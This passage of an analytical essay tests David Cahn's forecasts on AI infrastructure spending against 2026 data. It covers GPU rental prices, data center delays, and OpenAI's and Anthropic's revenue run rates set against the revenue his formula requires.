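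Later figures come from 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, which reports data from the price tracker Silicon Data, and from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article from December. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports the falls in November. The H200 is an upgraded H100, and the B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Spot prices are for GPUs rented at short notice.

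| Period | GPU and type of price | Price per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to spring 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 to $2.35 | about +40% |
| May to November 2026 | B200, spot (Silicon Data) | | +28% |
| May to November 2026 | B200, 12-month contract (Silicon Data) | | +22% |
| May to November 2026 | B200, 24-month contract (Silicon Data) | | +14% |
| Early August to early September 2026 | H100 (Ornn) | $2.69 to $3.28 | +22% |
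| September to early December 2026 | B200 (Ornn) | $6.38 to $8.92 | +40% |
| September to early December 2026 | B200 (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52 to $6.62 | +20% |
| Mid-October to late November 2026 | B300 (Ornn) | | −24% |
| Early to late November 2026 | H200 (Ornn) | | −16% |
| Early to late November 2026 | B200 (Ornn) | | −9% |

Prices from different rows are hard to compare. In mid-October, one index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Switching from the first measure to the second could make prices appear to rise 29% when they hadn't changed.

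The falls in November revived talk of a glut. SpaceX, which rents out many Nvidia GPUs, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* asked whether some developers had committed to more servers than they could use.

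Part of the drop came from new US rules that stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which made those chips available to other customers. Charlie Shiner, who runs the markets division at Ornn, called it a one-time dip. The head of one small cloud company estimated that about a gigawatt of computing might return to the market, too little for a serious glut. Even after the dip, a B200 cost 40% more on Ornn than three months earlier.

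Three years after Cahn's forecast, there is still no lasting glut, though one could come in 2027. Parekh cites a June estimate from J.P. Morgan that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The contract prices also suggest that customers expect some relief, since the B200's price rose least for the longest commitment.

High rents don't answer Cahn's question about revenue, however, because a cloud company can do very well even if its tenants pay with venture capital instead of revenue. 中财网 reports that a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in roughly nine months. Rented out around the clock at $8.92 an hour, the chip brings in about $59,000 in that time.

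Cahn's 2024 forecast that computing would become a cheap commodity has come half true. The market now has features of a commodity market, including price indexes from Ornn and Silicon Data. In November, S&P launched another under Platts, its brand for oil and other commodity prices. But computing has not become cheap to rent, and its price has varied by customer. Until November, SpaceX's small customers paid up to 50% more than its large ones.

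### Results, delays and adoption

In *Steel, Servers and Power*, Cahn expected the capex of 2024 to produce results between late 2025 and early 2026. His timing was good. Nishball and colleagues say AI agents began to work well in December 2025, and Cahn acknowledged in July 2026 that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning back the money. But he had predicted only when investors would find out whether larger models could bring in new revenue, which is easier than predicting whether they could. The new data centers also weren't the only reason for the progress, since Nishball and colleagues showed that software changes alone could raise a GPU's output about fourteenfold.

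Cahn's *AI in 2026*, published in December 2025, predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers. Estimates from the data firm Sightline Climate seemed to confirm this in February. As many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late, and up to 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* cited a similar Bloomberg estimate for the United States, where only 5 GW of a planned 12 to 16 GW was under construction.

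SemiAnalysis rejected these figures in June. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reported that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW. Over six months, the firm's forecast of year-end capacity in North America had changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending this forecast because it sells it, but its explanation is convincing. Sightline's count included projects that developers had announced without customers, equipment or permits, and SemiAnalysis had never expected those to open in 2026.

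Some serious projects were delayed. A site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to have 100 megawatts running by the end of 2025 but had about 25 in mid-December. Oracle told investors in June that a campus in New Mexico would be ready in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029 because the gas pipeline it depends on hasn't been approved. Cahn was right that many projects would fall behind schedule, but on the evidence up to June, the delays had barely affected the hyperscalers' total. He also said that one sign of trouble would be hyperscalers storing new chips in warehouses because they had nowhere to install them. In December 2026, 中财网 still described a shortage of data center space for chips as a worry about the future.

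Cahn wrote in the same essay that the new consensus put artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, in the 2030s at the earliest. Even his own firm had no such consensus, as Sequoia Capital's homepage lists an essay by his colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang under the title "2026: This is AGI". Much depends on the definition, but progress in 2026 has made Cahn's date look late. He himself attributed that year's jump in capex to agents that can work on long tasks.

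Cahn's prediction that adoption would keep rising fast has held up best. Phillips reports that use of AI surged in 2026. But spending, which Cahn's calculation depends on, slowed sharply as prices fell. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which handles companies' cards and expenses, told Phillips that the businesses using AI the most were also slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model now does much of the work.

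## What AI companies earn, set against the requirement

OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing too. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The Journal's report attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI responded that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, which is consistent with a stall that began when the quarter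 ended.

Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept growing. In July 2026 Cahn cited a rumor that Anthropic's run rate had reached $60 billion. The company has since published its accounts in an S-1, the filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public, and they show that the rumor was not exaggerated. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion of revenue in the quarter to September, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These quarterly figures are unaudited. The latest one, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion a year. In a November 10 amendment to the filing, Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion on October 31, about $10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue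 Run Rate Jumped*.

The figures for August 2026 come from Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Most of the run rates for earlier dates come from the investor site InterCapital, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* and *OpenAI vs Anthropic* in the newsletter aiafterhours.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
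| September 2023 | $1B | |
| January 2024 | | $0.09B |
| Mid-2024 | $3.4B | |
| End of 2024 | | $1B |
| June–July 2025 | $10B | $4B |
| End of 2025 | $20B | $9B |
| Spring 2026 | $24B | $30B |
| Late May 2026 | | $47B |
| August 2026 | over $40B | over $65B |
| End of September 2026 | about $50B | about $71B |
| End of October 2026 | | about $81B |
| End of November 2026 | about $50B | |

The two start-ups alone now bring in almost twice the $71 billion that Cahn assumed for the whole industry in 2023.

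### Run rates and booked revenue

A company's run rate can far exceed the revenue it books. Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion but booked only $4.6 billion that year, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The difference has since grown. Anthropic booked about $35 billion over the year to September 2026, less than half its October run rate.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, then adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its own, but The Decoder describes a similar method that multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and customers can cut their usage much faster than they can leave an annual contract.

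Anthropic warned in its filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Growth in its booked revenue has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The company also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, and it could lose some of that revenue by enforcing its rules.

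Run rates are still the fairer figure to compare with Cahn's requirement, because he also annualizes Nvidia's sales. Comparing a full year of booked AI revenue with a year-end rate of chip purchases would make the gap look wider than it is.

### The same money in several accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue from sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a business pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and lists the cloud provider's share as a cost. For some of these sales, OpenAI counts only its own share, which Semafor puts at 20 cents on the dollar. Both methods follow US accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the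 product. Anthropic considers itself to be that company, while OpenAI considers it to be Microsoft for sales through Azure.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's run rate would have been up to $8 billion higher if it had counted these sales in full, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Anthropic supposedly overtook OpenAI that April, with a run rate of about $30 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion, but OpenAI's could have been as high as $32 billion under Anthropic's method. By the autumn, Anthropic was ahead under either method.

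Cahn's requirement covers only what final users pay, so the figure to compare with it is the full price of each sale, with nothing added for the cloud provider's share or the AI company's spending on computing. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or $58 for every $100 of revenue. If a cloud provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale and Anthropic spends $58 on computing, the companies' revenues add up to $178, although the customer paid only $100.

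The cloud providers' own results are hard to use because they cover more than AI and overlap with AI companies' revenue. In the third quarter, revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39% to $46.0 billion, and Google Cloud's revenue grew 103%. Amazon doesn't say how much of AWS's revenue came from Anthropic, but some of the overlap is visible. SemiAnalysis attributed a rise in AWS's profit margin in early 2026 mainly to customers spending more on Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon service that sells access to AI models. Anthropic's revenue already includes Amazon's cut of those sales.

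AI companies' revenue can also differ from what final users pay when the AI company's customer is a reseller. Spellbook, for example, buys access to AI models and sells contract-review software to lawyers. For Cahn's purposes, the right figure is what the lawyers pay. If Spellbook charges more than it pays for the models, the AI companies' revenue leaves out the difference. If a start-up sells below cost and covers the loss with venture capital, the AI companies' revenue is higher than what final users pay. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the practices of a few buyers could noticeably raise or lower the total.

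### Suppliers that finance their customers

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and all three resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

People call such arrangements circular because the investor's money comes back to it as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue and buys more chips to keep up with demand, so Nvidia's sales rise too, all before any final user has paid. Ehsan notes that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet put into Anthropic comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the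 investment. Nvidia's guarantees for its cloud customers carry a similar risk, since they help buyers finance chips that haven't yet earned anything.

The investments also affect reported profits. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the rising value of its stake in Anthropic. Amazon's shareholders benefit if it can sell the stake at that price, but the gain doesn't show that customer revenue is repaying the cost of the data centers.

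Circular financing inflates the sales of clouds and chip makers more than those of AI companies. If Amazon invests in Anthropic, the investment doesn't appear in Anthropic's revenue. Counting only what AI companies receive from their customers therefore removes most of the distortion, but not the part caused by start-ups that pay for AI with venture capital.

Much of the cloud providers' future income also depends on Anthropic's growth. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the October rate, that year's payments would take 86% of it. The company has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could keep paying for some time without new revenue. Investors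 would then be paying for the data centers, as they did for many of the GPUs that Cahn wrote about in 2023.

### How much of the requirement customers cover

A rough estimate of end-customer revenue can start with the two AI companies and add an allowance for everyone else.

The low case adds OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates and counts nothing for other companies. Anthropic's mid-2024 figure is interpolated between $87 million in January and $1 billion in December. OpenAI's $10 billion in mid-2025 falls between aiafterhours' figures of $6 billion for 2024 and $20 billion for the end of 2025.

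The high case raises OpenAI's revenue by a third to count sales through partners at full price, since $8 billion was a third of its run rate in spring 2026. It then adds $70 billion for all other companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. That is the sum of Cahn's placeholders from 2023, which he later thought were probably too high for the big technology companies.

The requirement for each date includes only the versions Cahn had published by then, converted at five-year lives.

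| | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.4B | $10B | $50B |
| Anthropic | $0.3B | $4B | $81B |
| **Low case** | **$3.7B** | **$14B** | **$131B** |
| Addition for OpenAI's sales through partners | $1.1B | $3.3B | $17B |
| Allowance for other companies | $70B | $70B | $70B |
| **High case** | **$75B** | **$87B** | **$218B** |
| Annual requirement on the building so far | $160B | $328B | $628B |
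| Share covered | 2–47% | 4–27% | 21–35% |
| Annual requirement if that year's capex continued | $600B | $840B | $1.5T |
| Share covered | 0.6–12% | 1.7–10% | 9–15% |

In the low case, the share of required revenue that is covered has risen about ninefold since mid-2024. In the high case, it fell from 47% to 27% and then recovered only to 35%. But the high figures for 2024 and 2025 consist almost entirely of the $70 billion allowance, which in mid-2024 was about 19 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earned together.

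It is much more likely that the share has risen. It could have stayed level since mid-2024 only if other companies earned nearly $30 billion a year from AI then and earn nothing now.

The share of the $628 billion that AI revenue covers is less certain than the direction in which it is moving. Every $63 billion of AI revenue at companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic adds ten percentage points to the share, and better advertising at Google and Meta could supply some of that revenue. Covering the full $628 billion would take about $497 billion a year from these other companies, compared with AWS's entire annual revenue of $184 billion at its third-quarter rate.

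Other adjustments lower the share. Using Anthropic's booked quarter instead of its run rate reduces the low case to $118 billion, or 19% of the requirement. Nvidia's latest forecast raises the 2026 version of the requirement from $1.5 trillion to about $1.8 trillion, and the annual requirement for the building so far to about $688 billion. The original low and high cases would then cover 19–32% of the $688 billion. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's TPUs and has committed to up to 5 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips. Cahn's Nvidia formula leaves out such chips, so some of Anthropic's revenue has to repay equipment that isn't in the requirement.

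Timing, by contrast, makes the gap between revenue and the requirement look larger. The requirement is calculated as if every chip were already producing revenue, but companies have only just bought many of the 2026 chips, and some are not yet running. AI revenue should rise as these chips come into use, if there are customers for them.

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 4.5-fold in less than a year, from $29 billion at the end of 2025 to $131 billion. Another increase like that would bring it to about $590 billion, still short of the 2027 requirement, which would be $928 billion even if capex stayed level. A repeat also seems unlikely, because OpenAI's growth has stalled and Anthropic's is slowing.

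For the computing it uses, Anthropic nearly meets Cahn's standard of two dollars of revenue per dollar of data center cost. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure was $2.08 in the second quarter and $1.72 in the third. That spending includes training, as Cahn's formula does. It also includes the profit of the companies that rent out the computers, so revenue per dollar of underlying cost is higher. The ratio fell in the third quarter mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

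OpenAI is much further away. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the last quarter. OpenAI's revenue that quarter can't have been much above $12.5 billion if its run rate only reached $50 billion at the end of September, so it spent more than two dollars for each dollar it earned.

Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on computing at its third-quarter rate. The $628 billion requirement implies about $314 billion a year of data center costs, so Anthropic pays roughly an eighth of that. Most of the gap therefore comes from equipment that other companies use, or that nobody uses yet.

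### Cahn on AI coding

In July 2026, Cahn saw a clearer path to repayment in AI coding, in large part because of Anthropic's growth. In 2023, he had seen OpenAI as the company sustaining the industry's revenue. Anthropic's Claude Code, launched in February 2025, can edit a company's software, run tests and fix what fails. An agent that works this way calls the model many times per task, so one programmer can use far more computing than someone asking a chatbot questions.

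Sacra's breakdown of Anthropic's revenue separates usage fees from subscriptions but not coding from other work, so it is unclear how much comes from coding. Cahn also had a reason to view the company favorably, because his firm, Sequoia, was one of the four that led its $65 billion funding round in May, about two months before he wrote.

He did not estimate how much of the $1.5 trillion coding could bring in. According to a line under the essay, probably a reader's comment, the numbers would require "another Claude code or o1 moment" (o1 was OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering). One such moment would not be enough. Anthropic's run rate rose by $72 billion in the first ten months of 2026, and reaching $628 billion a year would take about seven more increases of that size in the low case and nearly six in the high case.
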